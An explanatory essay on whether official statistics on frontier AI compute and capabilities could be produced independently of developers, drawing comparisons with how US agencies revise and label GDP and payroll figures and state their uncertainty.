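# Government statistics on frontier AI compute and capabilities: could they be measured independently of developers?

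## What would these statistics count, and who produces the numbers now?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build. Statistics on it would cover how much computing power ("compute") these companies use and what their models can do. Most of the figures that are now public come from the companies themselves or from private researchers' estimates. Official statistics are figures that a state body publishes under set rules on method, timing, impartiality and confidentiality, such as those for gross domestic product (GDP) and employment.

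Governments have begun to count AI, but mainly its economic side. Arora (2026), the director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, divided statistical agencies' work on AI into measuring its production, its use, and its effects on workers and productivity. He promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year. On 29 September an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". After that date, BEA's *Innovation* page listed the statistics under the new name, but still as planned. For now, economists have to infer AI's share from other categories. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported that Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 of a percentage point to US growth in the first quarter, and that they complained that the national accounts have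 no line for it. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) notes that the 2025 international standard for national accounts treats AI as a distinct asset, so that gap may narrow.

All of these figures concern money, jobs and business use. They do not show how many chips Anthropic can use, or whether this year's models can break into a network that last year's could not.

### The quantities

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer chip. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing rate.

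*Compute stock* is the number of AI chips a company or country has available at a given time, whether owned or rented. Including rented chips matters because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

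*Training compute* is the total FLOP used to train one model. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100 running at its full rated speed (nearly 2×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second) would take about 8,000 years to perform that many operations, and a million H100s would take about three days. Larger runs may well exist, since outsiders can list only the runs they can estimate.

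*Compute allocation* is the division of a company's compute among research, training, serving customers and other uses. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference, which means running finished models for users. A company can change its allocation while its stock of compute stays the same. It could also double its stock and train nothing larger than before, if all the new chips went to serving customers.

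The most familiar measure of capability is a model's score on an *AI benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The American company Scale AI built a benchmark called DualChem in partnership with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% of DualChem's 600 chemistry questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

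A model's *success rate* is the share of its attempts at a task, or at one kind of task, that succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that the success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*.

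A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours, and fewer of the longer ones, its 50% time horizon is two hours, even if the model itself needs only ten minutes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series of time horizons.

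### Three grades of evidence

Any of these quantities can rest on stronger or weaker evidence. A *self-report* is a figure that a company gives about itself and that nobody else has checked. A typical example is the table of benchmark scores in a developer's launch announcement.

An *audited self-report* is a company's figure that an outsider has checked against the company's own records. For compute allocation, this is still a proposal. Dean and Larsen (2026) suggested in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all its computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and that a third-party auditor verify them. In their invented example, 64% of compute goes to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. The auditor would still work from the company's logs, so could miss a job that was never logged.

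An *independent measurement* comes from tests, instruments or records that the measured company does not control. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced a platform that grades models on data that only NIST supplies (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers will find it harder to train a model on the test answers because they have not seen them.

Published figures often mix the grades. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, but this outside estimate depends on OpenAI's own statement that its compute drew 1.9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the calculation. It allows for rounding and for a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings rather than the computing equipment alone. It then converts power into chips using the mix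 that Nvidia was selling at the time, which gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Outsiders can inspect every step of this except the starting figure, which is the power OpenAI stated. The model leaves only a little room for error in that figure, with the true power mostly between 10% below and 20% above it. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 1.64 million. The agreement between the two results makes a gross exaggeration less likely, although the reported spending isn't audited either.

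The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Because it comes from a rival, the figure is neither a self-report nor an independent measurement. Epoch AI treated it as potentially biased and gave it a wider margin of error.

### Who publishes what

| Quantity | Who publishes it | Evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
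| Compute stock, worldwide | Epoch AI | Estimate from financial reports and analysts' figures | Quarterly data |
| Compute stock, by developer | OpenAI, as electrical power; Epoch AI, for five developers | Self-report; estimates that mix self-reports, filings and data-centre analysis | Year-end figures |
| Training compute | Some developers; Epoch AI | Self-report, or an outside estimate | Model by model |
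| Compute allocation | Epoch AI, for OpenAI | Estimate from reported figures | Occasionally |
| Benchmark score | Developers; Epoch AI; Scale AI | Self-report if the developer runs the test, independent measurement if an outsider does | As new models appear |
| Success rate on a task | AISI; developers | AISI's own tests; self-report | AISI's first trends report covered two years of testing |
| Time horizon | METR | METR's own tests | As METR tests new models |

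AISI is the only government body with its own row in the table, and it is a testing institute rather than a statistical agency. A *testing institute*, such as AISI or CAISI, runs experiments on the models themselves. A *statistical agency*, such as BEA or the US Census Bureau, gathers data from many respondents, keeps each one's answers confidential and publishes totals. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, described the institute's first trends report as the most robust public evidence from any government body on the speed of AI progress.

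A *regulator* sets and enforces rules for companies, and may also do its own testing. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the example of the US road safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets safety standards. The United States has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI. A full set of figures would probably need both statistical agencies, which know how to handle confidential returns but have no laboratory for testing models, and the testing institutes, which have the laboratory but don't survey data centres.

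### Where the idea comes from

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) is the fullest early proposal for government monitoring of AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from inside a developer. They wanted governments to build a standing capacity to measure AI development, which meant gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and to monitor it, which meant repeating the measurements to reveal changes.

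Whittlestone and Clark began with AI systems already on the market, which governments would test for bias, robustness and potential misuse. Their precedent was the testing of face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and in 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such periodic audits to become continuous, with a steady stream of results.

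They also wanted governments to track capabilities still in development through research publications, benchmark results and the inputs to progress, including talent, data and compute. Governments would track the share of each input that different actors control. Compute could serve as an early warning, because the amount used to develop a language model is directly related to its potential for benefit and harm. Governments could estimate the compute used from research papers.

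They argued against leaving the job to the market because, if governments did not act, companies would most likely fund measurement schemes that served "narrow commercial interests rather than broad, civic interests". Industry might also gain control of the standards for assessing AI and end up assessing itself. They doubted that indexes run by companies or think tanks would last as long as a function mandated by government. These predictions have come true only in part. Epoch AI and METR are nonprofits, not trade bodies, but much of what Epoch AI can count depends on what companies choose to disclose.

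Under the scheme, government would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure (datasets, search tools, indexes), while outside researchers with grants or contracts would do the work that needed deeper expertise. For example, they would read technical papers to judge how far a new capability had advanced.

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said that a government should seek no more information from companies than an ordinary customer could get. Elsewhere they allowed for confidential exchanges about security threats, but their general rule was to work from public material. That rule now looks like the weakest point of their plan. It mattered little in 2021, because developers still commonly published compute figures with their models. But in 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its training compute, size or hardware, citing competition and safety.

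Two British proposals that year tried to deal with the new secrecy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, compared AI monitoring with inflation statistics, which combine thousands of prices into a single estimate. Its *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) recommended that the UK government start small pilots immediately. In one, the government would aggregate, and possibly publish, data on broad compute use and demand. It would also ask developers to give notice when they began large training runs. Unlike Whittlestone and Clark, the institute was willing to consider compulsory disclosure, including on compute, and it gave sector regulators a large role in interpreting the results.

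The other proposal, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, appeared on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It proposes a "training run report", which a developer would send to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence before training, during it, and before and after release. The report would give the FLOP used, the number and type of chips, their location, and the results of every capability test. A policy manager and two experts could run the pilot.

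GovAI's proposed pilot would have relied on voluntary company reports, so developers would have supplied all the compute figures. They might also have offered early access to finished models, but the plan included no audit of the reports. Only a few trusted officials would have seen the unredacted versions, so the scheme would have been closer to a confidential briefing than to a statistic. GovAI acknowledged that reporting might also discourage developers from running tests likely to reveal risks, and suggested assurances about how officials could use the information.

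Brookings' *Counting AI* still relies partly on voluntary company data. It proposes an index of AI adoption that combines official surveys with usage data from AI providers. Without an audit, the provider data would again be self-reported.

### What the figures would be for, and the case against

The simplest use of these statistics is planning. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small office tracking the growth of compute could have foreseen the shortage of electricity for AI years earlier. The same figures would help a government compare its position with that of other countries and direct research funding.

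Early warning is a more ambitious use of these statistics. IFP, an American think tank, describes the US government as largely unprepared for the jump in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. Weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. But IFP also writes that warnings had been circulating for more than a year, so a lack of information cannot have been the only problem. An official series might have carried more weight than scattered warnings, but people might still not have acted on it.

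Figures could also support agreements to slow AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States and China prepare ways to verify such measures. This use requires the strongest evidence, because a company or country bound by a limit has a reason to misreport.

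Private groups already collect much of this data. Epoch AI maintains free databases of more than 3,200 AI models, of chip sales and of data centres, and tracks results on over 40 benchmarks. It publishes its methods and gives uncertainty intervals for its estimates of developers' compute. State bodies are not obviously more dependable. AP reported in November 2026 that CAISSI, which has a budget of $10 million a year, had stopped publishing its research.

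Private groups cannot compel companies to answer their questions. Epoch AI's interval for Google DeepMind's compute is wide, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, largely because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other business. It overlaps so much with the interval for OpenAI that outsiders cannot be sure which of the two had more compute at the end of 2025. A statistical agency using the same public sources would face the same uncertainty. The case for having a government produce these statistics therefore depends on whether it can get better evidence than Epoch AI can, through legal powers or its own tests and records.

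The other objection is that an official number can lend false authority to a weak measure. People trust inflation figures partly because of who publishes them, and they might extend that trust to an AI benchmark that does not deserve it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which favours monitoring, warned that a system can score highly on a test but do worse elsewhere if its training data included the test questions. It also cited the European Commission's own monitoring project, which found that such metrics alone do not give policymakers an adequate picture of what AI can do. NIST and Scale AI keep their questions secret, which helps with leaked answers but not with choosing what to test. The objection is stronger against capability figures than against compute figures. Better data can correct a wrong count of chips, but even if a government had carefully checked a score of 67% on DualChem, the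 score would not show how much practical help a model gives to someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

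## How do statistical agencies publish a figure they expect to revise?

Statistical agencies usually publish before their data are complete. Tax returns are among the fullest records of what American businesses earn, but they take years to reach the GDP figures. The business tax data that BEA planned to add in September 2026 were for 2023, according to its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). In a May 2026 review of its own reliability, BEA noted that if it waited for the Economic Census, GDP would come out only once every five years.

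The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes a provisional estimate of GDP about 30 days after each quarter ends. A provisional estimate is based on incomplete data and released with notice that it will change. The later change is called a revision if the agency planned it and made it because better data or methods had become available. An office that counted AI chips would also have to choose between speed and completeness, because chip makers and cloud companies report their sales and spending weeks after the period ends.

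### GDP: three estimates and an annual update

BEA reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. Its first figure for the second quarter of 2026 was 1.5%, equivalent to 0.4% growth within the quarter. Annualizing makes revisions look about four times larger than they would as changes to the quarter's own growth.

The *advance estimate* comes first, before some monthly surveys have covered the whole quarter. For BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), the agency had retail sales for April, May and June, but construction spending only for April and May, so it projected the June figure. It had even less data on software and research spending, so it relied mainly on employment data and a "judgmental trend", meaning its analysts judged how the series was likely to continue.

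BEA lists these gaps by component in the technical notes to the release and links to a table of its source data and assumptions. It also gives the date of the next release and warns that the new data will replace the current data. Where it has too little data, it leaves the cell blank. For example, every advance estimate omits real gross domestic income, which measures the economy by what people and companies earn.

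The *second estimate* follows about 60 days after the quarter ends. BEA's *Spotlight on GDP Estimates* describes it as having fuller data and relying less on projections. For the first quarter of 2026, BEA (2026) cut growth from 2.0% to 1.6% at this stage, mainly because investment and consumer spending were weaker than it first estimated.

The *third estimate* comes after about 90 days. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) revised first-quarter growth back up to 2.1%. The agency had updated its international trade accounts and found fewer imports, which are subtracted when calculating GDP. Late results from a Census Bureau survey of service companies partly offset this increase by lowering the estimate of consumer spending. In BEA's release of the same name (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025, new data on wholesalers'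 inventories lowered estimated growth from 0.7% to 0.5%.

The third estimate isn't final either. Each September BEA carries out an *annual update*, which reopens the estimates for at least the previous five years. It adds annual surveys, tax data and government budget data that did not exist when the quarterly estimates came out. About every five years, a *comprehensive update* adds the most detailed data. Revisions to the quarterly estimates mostly incorporate new data, annual updates can also introduce new methods, and BEA saves larger changes of definition for comprehensive updates.

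One of the method changes planned for 2026 concerned the price of legal services, which BEA needs to separate growth in the services from increases in their price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles US figures on prices and employment, last published a consumer price index for legal services for September 2024. After that, it gave BEA unpublished values that moved erratically and did not meet its own quality guidelines. BEA adjusted the January and March 2026 values by hand and disclosed this in its third estimate for the quarter. Users could follow both this temporary fix and the planned permanent one, which was to replace the whole series from 2024 onwards with a price index built from other data.

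Annual updates can change growth estimates for past years. BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) raised the estimate for 2022 from 1.9% to 2.5% and the estimate for 2023 from 2.5% to 2.9%.

### How large are the revisions?

Two averages summarise a record of revisions. Let F be the first figure for a quarter, L the later figure for the same quarter, and n the number of quarters.

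Mean revision = the sum of (L − F), divided by n

Mean absolute revision = the sum of |L − F|, divided by n

The vertical bars mean the sign is dropped, so a revision of −0.9 counts as 0.9. The mean revision measures bias, the tendency of first figures to be too low or too high. The mean absolute revision measures how far first figures typically move in either direction. The three most recent quarters with a third estimate, as BEA published them, show how different the two measures can be.

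| Quarter | Advance | Second | Third | Third minus advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% | −0.9 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% | +0.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% | +0.7 |

The revisions add up to −0.1, so the mean revision is about −0.03 of a percentage point. Their absolute values add up to 1.7, so the mean absolute revision is about 0.57. The mean revision is near zero because BEA overstated growth in one quarter and understated it in another, and the two errors nearly cancelled. It therefore makes the advance estimates look more accurate than they were. The small revision for the first quarter of 2026 also combines a fall of 0.4 and a rise of 0.5.

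The last row is not quite comparable with the others. BEA released the third estimate for the second quarter on the same day as its annual update, so the +0.7 probably reflects changes in method as well as late data.

Three quarters are also too few to show that the estimates are unbiased. According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), third-quarter growth was 4.3%, up from an advance estimate of 3.4%. If the third estimate, due on 23 December, leaves that figure unchanged, the mean absolute revision over four quarters will be 0.65 percentage points and the mean revision will be +0.2, so the apparent lack of bias will disappear.

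The third-quarter revision also shows how one agency's figures depend on another's. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because BLS had revised its software prices. When an agency finds that prices rose less than it thought, the same spending counts as more software. Economists polled by Reuters had expected growth of only 3.5%, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). A total in H100-equivalents could change in a similar way, because a new conversion rate between chips would alter it even if nobody had bought or scrapped any chips.

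The long-run record is a better guide to bias than a handful of quarters. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) covers 1996 to 2022. From the advance to the third estimate, the mean revision was 0.1 percentage points and the mean absolute revision was 0.6, so the recent quarters are fairly typical. From the advance estimate to the latest available figure, which includes annual and comprehensive updates, the mean revision was also 0.1, but the mean absolute revision was about 1.3. Most of the revision therefore comes after the third estimate, when the public is largely no longer following the figure.

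BEA's May 2026 review reports smaller revisions, with an average change of 0.52 percentage points between the advance and third estimates from 2000 to 2024. It also finds that these changes have more than halved since 2010–2014. But it follows national GDP only through the first 90 days, when the figures move least. BEA chose this period because most changes of method come later and it wanted to isolate the effect of fuller data. The larger number is still the better guide to how far today's figure may end up from the final one.

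Whether revisions of this size matter depends on the question. BEA found that 95% of the time, its quarterly estimates correctly showed whether the economy was growing or shrinking. About 78% of the time, they correctly showed whether growth was above, near or below its trend.

Smaller units are harder to measure than totals. BEA's first estimates of GDP growth for individual states changed by an average of 1.92 points by the next annual update. The national average of 0.52 isn't directly comparable, because the state revisions cover a longer period and include changes in method. Still, the difference suggests that official estimates for a single AI developer would need larger revisions than an estimate for the industry.

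### Payroll employment: a survey anchored to tax records

The monthly US count of jobs comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies, which together account for roughly a third of payroll jobs outside farming. BLS normally publishes its first figure early in the following month and marks the figures for the two most recent months with a "p" for preliminary.

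BLS revises each month's figure twice because many employers answer late. Most of the late answers arrive in time for the first revision. Just over 55% of the sample has answered by the first reading, about 91% by the second and more than 93% by the third, according to *BLS Benchmark Revisions*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland (Pinheiro and Quinlan, 2026).

Waiting longer would do little to reduce the remaining error, because late answers don't cause all of it. A new company creates jobs before it can enter the sample. A company that has closed stops answering, and BLS can't immediately tell it from one that is slow to respond. BLS fills both gaps with a statistical model of how many businesses open and close, and the model can be wrong for months.

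BLS therefore carries out a *benchmark revision* once a year, adjusting the survey's estimates to match a nearly complete count of jobs. Most of the count comes from employers' unemployment insurance returns, which cover about 97% of jobs. BLS adds the rest from other records, such as those of the Railroad Retirement Board, to reach a total for March. The benchmark revision is this total minus the survey's estimate for the same month.

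BLS publishes a preliminary estimate of the revision to its employment figures months before it changes them. The *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Technical Note* (2026) warns users that the published figures do not yet reflect this revision. The final revision follows in February, with the January jobs report. Until then, users know that the current figures are probably wrong and by roughly how much.

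BLS's preliminary revision for March 2025 was −911,000 jobs. The final revision was −862,000, so the preliminary figure was off by 49,000. Both figures are from data without seasonal adjustment, which removes regular swings such as holiday hiring. With seasonal adjustment, the final revision was −898,000. The preliminary revision for March 2026 was only −79,000.

BLS spreads the March difference backwards in a straight line. February receives eleven-twelfths of it, January ten-twelfths, and so on to the previous April, which receives one-twelfth. With a difference of −862,000, BLS lowers February 2025 by about 790,000 jobs and April 2024 by about 72,000. Estimated job growth falls by about 72,000 in every month from April 2024 to March 2025. The straight line is a convention, because the March comparison shows how much error accumulated but not when it arose. BLS also recalculates the months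 after March from the new level, so the benchmark changes 21 months of unadjusted data.

The 2025 revision involved many jobs but a small share of the total. Pinheiro and Quinlan put it at −0.54% of the original level, just outside the range of plus or minus 0.5% that BLS has treated as normal. But people mostly follow the monthly change in employment, and an error that is tiny relative to some 160 million jobs can be large relative to one month's growth. Similarly, a statistical office might know the world's stock of AI chips to within a few per cent and still be badly wrong about how many a company had added that quarter.

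A benchmark of this kind depends on a second, almost complete record. The comparison catches errors from sampling and from the model of business openings and closures. It would not expose an employer who gave the same false number twice, because employers supply both the survey answers and the unemployment-insurance returns. An agency that surveyed AI chips in some data centres would also need a nearly complete count to check the survey against, such as one from sales or customs records.

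### Can anyone predict the revisions?

Large downward revisions before and after the BLS commissioner was dismissed in August 2025 raised the question of whether the payroll figures had become less reliable. Pinheiro and Quinlan checked the record from 1980 to 2025 for a break, meaning a date when the series began to behave differently. They used one test that searches for breaks at unknown dates and another that checks dates chosen beforehand. Neither test found a break, and extending the data back to 1965 made no difference.

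They also measured how much the benchmark and later seasonal adjustments had changed each month's estimated job growth. The mean revision was about −4,500 jobs, but half of the revisions fell outside the range from −59,000 to +57,000. Payroll estimates, like GDP estimates, have little bias but undergo sizeable revisions.

But Pinheiro and Quinlan also found that past benchmark revisions are correlated with later ones. A series can have no bias and still contain predictable error. Suppose an agency's revisions over six years were −1, −1, −1, +1, +1 and +1. They average zero, but anyone who predicted that each revision would have the same sign as the last would have been right four times out of five. If the first figures had used all the available information, past revisions would not have helped predict the next.

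To test for this, they checked whether earlier benchmark revisions helped to explain the employment figures newly published at each benchmark from 2010 to 2025, after allowing for past unemployment and the payroll figures already available. When they used all the earlier revisions, covering up to 26 months, the relationship was statistically significant at the 1% level every year. The relationship has weakened, though, since the latest results were significant only at the looser 10% level when they used just the more recent part of the earlier revisions.

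The finding gives analysts a reason to check past revisions before they trust a new payroll figure. It is less clear that BLS should build a correction into the figure itself. A statistically significant correlation can be too weak to improve a forecast much, and Pinheiro and Quinlan do not measure how much a correction would have reduced the errors. If the correlation continued to weaken, a correction fitted to old data could also make new figures worse. A more cautious option, also open to an agency with a new series on AI, is to publish the full record of revisions and let users make their own adjustments.

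### Labels, corrections and old versions

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis includes a GDP figure's status in the figure's name, as with "advance estimate". European agencies more often attach a letter to the value. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, uses "p" for provisional, "e" for estimated and "r" for revised. SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistical data, has similar codes for provisional and estimated values.

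Under the SDMX definitions, a value is *provisional* if the agency produced it by its usual method but considers a revision almost certain. A value is *estimated* if the agency had to work from limited data or extra calculations, and an estimated value may never change. A *revised* value replaces one the agency published earlier.

Because of the federal shutdown of October and November 2025, BLS could not collect consumer prices for October, and nobody could collect them later. BEA estimated the October index as the geometric mean of the September and November indexes (the square root of their product), as it explained in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). It printed dots in its comparison table where the missing BLS values would have been. Under the European system, the GDP growth figure would carry a "p" and the October price an "e". Epoch AI's figure of 1.74 million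 H100-equivalents for OpenAI would also carry an "e", because it is derived from a statement about electrical power.

The shutdown also disrupted BEA's usual names for its estimates. For the third quarter of 2025, BEA published an "initial estimate" of 4.3% in place of the normal sequence. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026) raised it to 4.4%, with a notice that this release replaced the third estimate planned for 19 December. If BEA had called the first figure "advance", users would have assumed that two more estimates were coming on the normal timetable.

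Sometimes the method is unsettled as well as the data. In the UK, a producer can label such figures "official statistics in development", meaning it is still testing them with users and may change how it compiles them. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's watchdog for official figures, adopted this label in 2023 to replace "experimental statistics", the term BEA's director used for the planned figures on the AI economy. The label can apply to a new series or to an existing one that is being reworked. An advance GDP estimate uses an established method but lacks some inputs. The first official series on AI compute would probably have both missing inputs and an unsettled method, so it would need to be labelled both "provisional" and "in development".

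A *correction* is an unplanned change to a published figure because someone made an error, such as copying a number into the wrong row. The European Statistics Code of Practice requires agencies to follow standard, open procedures for revisions, and to correct errors at the earliest possible date and tell the public. The UK's Code of Practice for Statistics also distinguishes scheduled revisions from unscheduled corrections. If an agency passed off its mistakes as revisions, users could not judge how careful it was. BEA's comparison of its GDP revisions may need a small correction, because it gives the average change from the advance to the latest estimate as 1.2 points in the text and 1.3 in the table.

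Agencies also fix their release dates in advance. In February 2026 BEA listed the dates of all its remaining GDP releases for the year, each at 8:30 a.m., and it has since announced dates for 2027. An agency that chose the date after seeing the figure could delay bad news or release it when few people would notice. A published calendar removes most of that freedom and makes any delay visible. When the shutdown forced BEA to move the advance estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 29 January to 20 February, it gave the original date and the reason. AI developers usually publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, on a date they choose.

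All of this works only if the old figures remain available. BEA keeps the original figures from each release in a public Data Archive and posts tables comparing each GDP estimate with the previous month's. A *vintage* is a data series as it stood on a given date. The Federal Reserve Banks of Philadelphia and St. Louis archive vintages of many series, and Pinheiro and Quinlan needed both archives to calculate their payroll revisions.

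Growth for the first quarter of 2026 was estimated at 2.0% on 30 April, 1.6% on 28 May and 2.1% on 25 June. The annual update on 30 September raised the estimate to 2.5%. Anyone judging a decision that an official made in early June needs to know that the latest estimate at the time was 1.6%.

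## How do they state uncertainty, and do readers take it in?

When BEA announced growth of 2.0% for the first quarter of 2026, the headline carried no margin of error. To find out how much such figures are usually revised, readers had to look up BEA's past record. The monthly US job count has a margin of error, given in a technical note to the release, but it accounts for less of the uncertainty than most readers would assume.

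### Five sources of error

*Sampling error* arises because an agency surveys only some employers, and a different sample would have given a different answer. *Non-response error* arises if the employers who don't answer differ from those who do. *Coverage error* arises when the agency's list of employers leaves some out. *Measurement error* arises when the agency records a wrong answer, whether the respondent lied or misread the question.

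*Conceptual doubt* is doubt about whether the agency counted the right thing, so it would remain even with perfect data. BLS's payroll survey counts a person with two jobs twice and leaves out many self-employed people. Its household survey counts each person once and includes those self-employed people. The two surveys can therefore produce different employment figures for the same month without either being wrong.

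| Source of error | In the payroll survey | In a survey of AI data centres | Does the usual confidence interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Another sample of employers would give another total | Another sample of data centres would give another total | Yes |
| Non-response | Some employers answer late or never | A large cloud company refuses to answer | No, though a smaller sample widens the interval |
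| Coverage | New businesses are not yet in the sample | The agency does not know about a new site | No |
| Measurement | An employer gives the wrong number of staff | An operator includes chips that it has not installed | No |
| Concept | A person with two jobs counts twice | Rented chips count for their owner, not their user | No |

A *confidence interval* is a range that an agency calculates from its sample. If the agency drew many samples and calculated a 90% interval from each, about 90% of those intervals would contain the true value, provided sampling was the only source of error. The sample holds no information about businesses missing from the list or about which answers are false, so the calculation cannot allow for either problem.

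There are so few frontier AI developers that an agency might survey all of them. It would then have no sampling error, so the usual confidence interval would have zero width even if half the companies had miscounted their chips.

### What a gain of 50,000 jobs establishes

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* of February 2026 gives a 90% interval of about plus or minus 122,000 for the monthly change in payroll jobs. BLS calculates this interval from the *standard error*, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another.

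90% interval = estimate ± 1.6 × standard error

The standard error is about 76,000 jobs. If BLS reports a gain of 50,000, the interval runs from −72,000 to +172,000. Based on sampling error alone, the true change is probably within that range. But the range includes zero, so employment may not have risen.

A gain of 50,000 is still the best single estimate, and the figure doesn't establish that employment stood still. If sampling were the only error and nothing else were known about the month, the chance that employment had risen would be about three in four. A reported gain of 250,000 would be much stronger evidence that employment rose, because even the bottom of its interval is a gain of 128,000. A news report that hiring "slowed" from 90,000 to 50,000 would rest on a difference far smaller than the margin of error on either number.

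BLS says in the note that the survey also has other errors, and it treats the annual benchmark revision as a rough proxy for total error. It reports that over the previous ten years the benchmark revision averaged 0.2% of employment in absolute terms and ranged from −0.4% to +0.3%. The revision for March 2025 was outside that range, at about −0.5%.

Much of that year's revision of −862,000 jobs probably came from sources that the monthly interval does not cover. If sampling errors were independent from month to month, they would partly cancel, and the 90% margin for twelve months together would be roughly 122,000 × √12, or 423,000 jobs, about half the size of the revision. The revision lowered each month's growth by about 72,000, enough to turn a reported gain of 50,000 into a loss of about 22,000.

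### Intervals from past revisions

An agency cannot calculate an interval for GDP the way BLS does for jobs, because GDP does not come from one random sample. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) builds GDP from many sources, some without published sampling errors. *Communicating Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2022) quotes an ONS statement that no statistical office in the G7 publishes a measure of GDP's sampling error.

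The alternative is to use past revisions. An analyst calculates their standard deviation, which measures their typical spread, and puts that spread around the newest estimate.

Galvão and Mitchell did this for British growth over the same quarter a year earlier. They followed each first estimate for four years, long enough for two rounds of annual benchmarking, and used quarters from 1993 to 2013. The standard deviation was 0.8 percentage points. They assumed that revisions follow a bell curve and average zero. For the first estimate for the third quarter of 2018, which was 1.5%, this gives:

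60% interval: 1.5 ± 0.84 × 0.8, or about 0.8% to 2.2%

95% interval: 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.8, or about −0.1% to 3.1%

There is only about a 30% chance that the later figure will fall between 1.2% and 1.8%.

This type of interval covers only the errors that later data or methods reveal. The ONS points out that a poor survey response makes an estimate less certain even if nobody revises it. The method also assumes that future revisions will resemble past ones, but revisions are often larger when the economy is turning. A new official series on AI compute would have no past revisions from which to calculate an interval. Epoch AI dealt with this problem by making assumptions about how far OpenAI's stated electrical power might be from the true figure.

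The Bank of England presents its intervals as a *fan chart*, which shows the range of likely values as shaded bands, usually darkest in the middle, that widen as the forecast reaches further ahead. The Bank also draws the bands over past quarters, because the ONS may still revise its figures for them. Galvão and Mitchell point out that the fan is almost as wide one quarter into the past as it is one quarter into the future. Since 2007, the Bank's estimates of the standard deviation for first releases have ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. The Bank was thus publishing a margin of error for ONS figures that the ONS left out of its own headlines.

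### "Incredible certitude"

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that agencies show "incredible certitude" when they publish a single number without a range. Some readers will think the number is free of error, while others will have to guess the size of the error and may guess badly.

Manski divides the uncertainty in official statistics into three types. *Transitory* uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive, for example between the advance and third estimates of GDP. *Permanent* uncertainty remains because better data will never come, for example when people refuse to answer a survey. *Conceptual* uncertainty concerns what the statistic means. Manski's example is seasonal adjustment, since there is no agreed definition of what employment would have been without the seasons.

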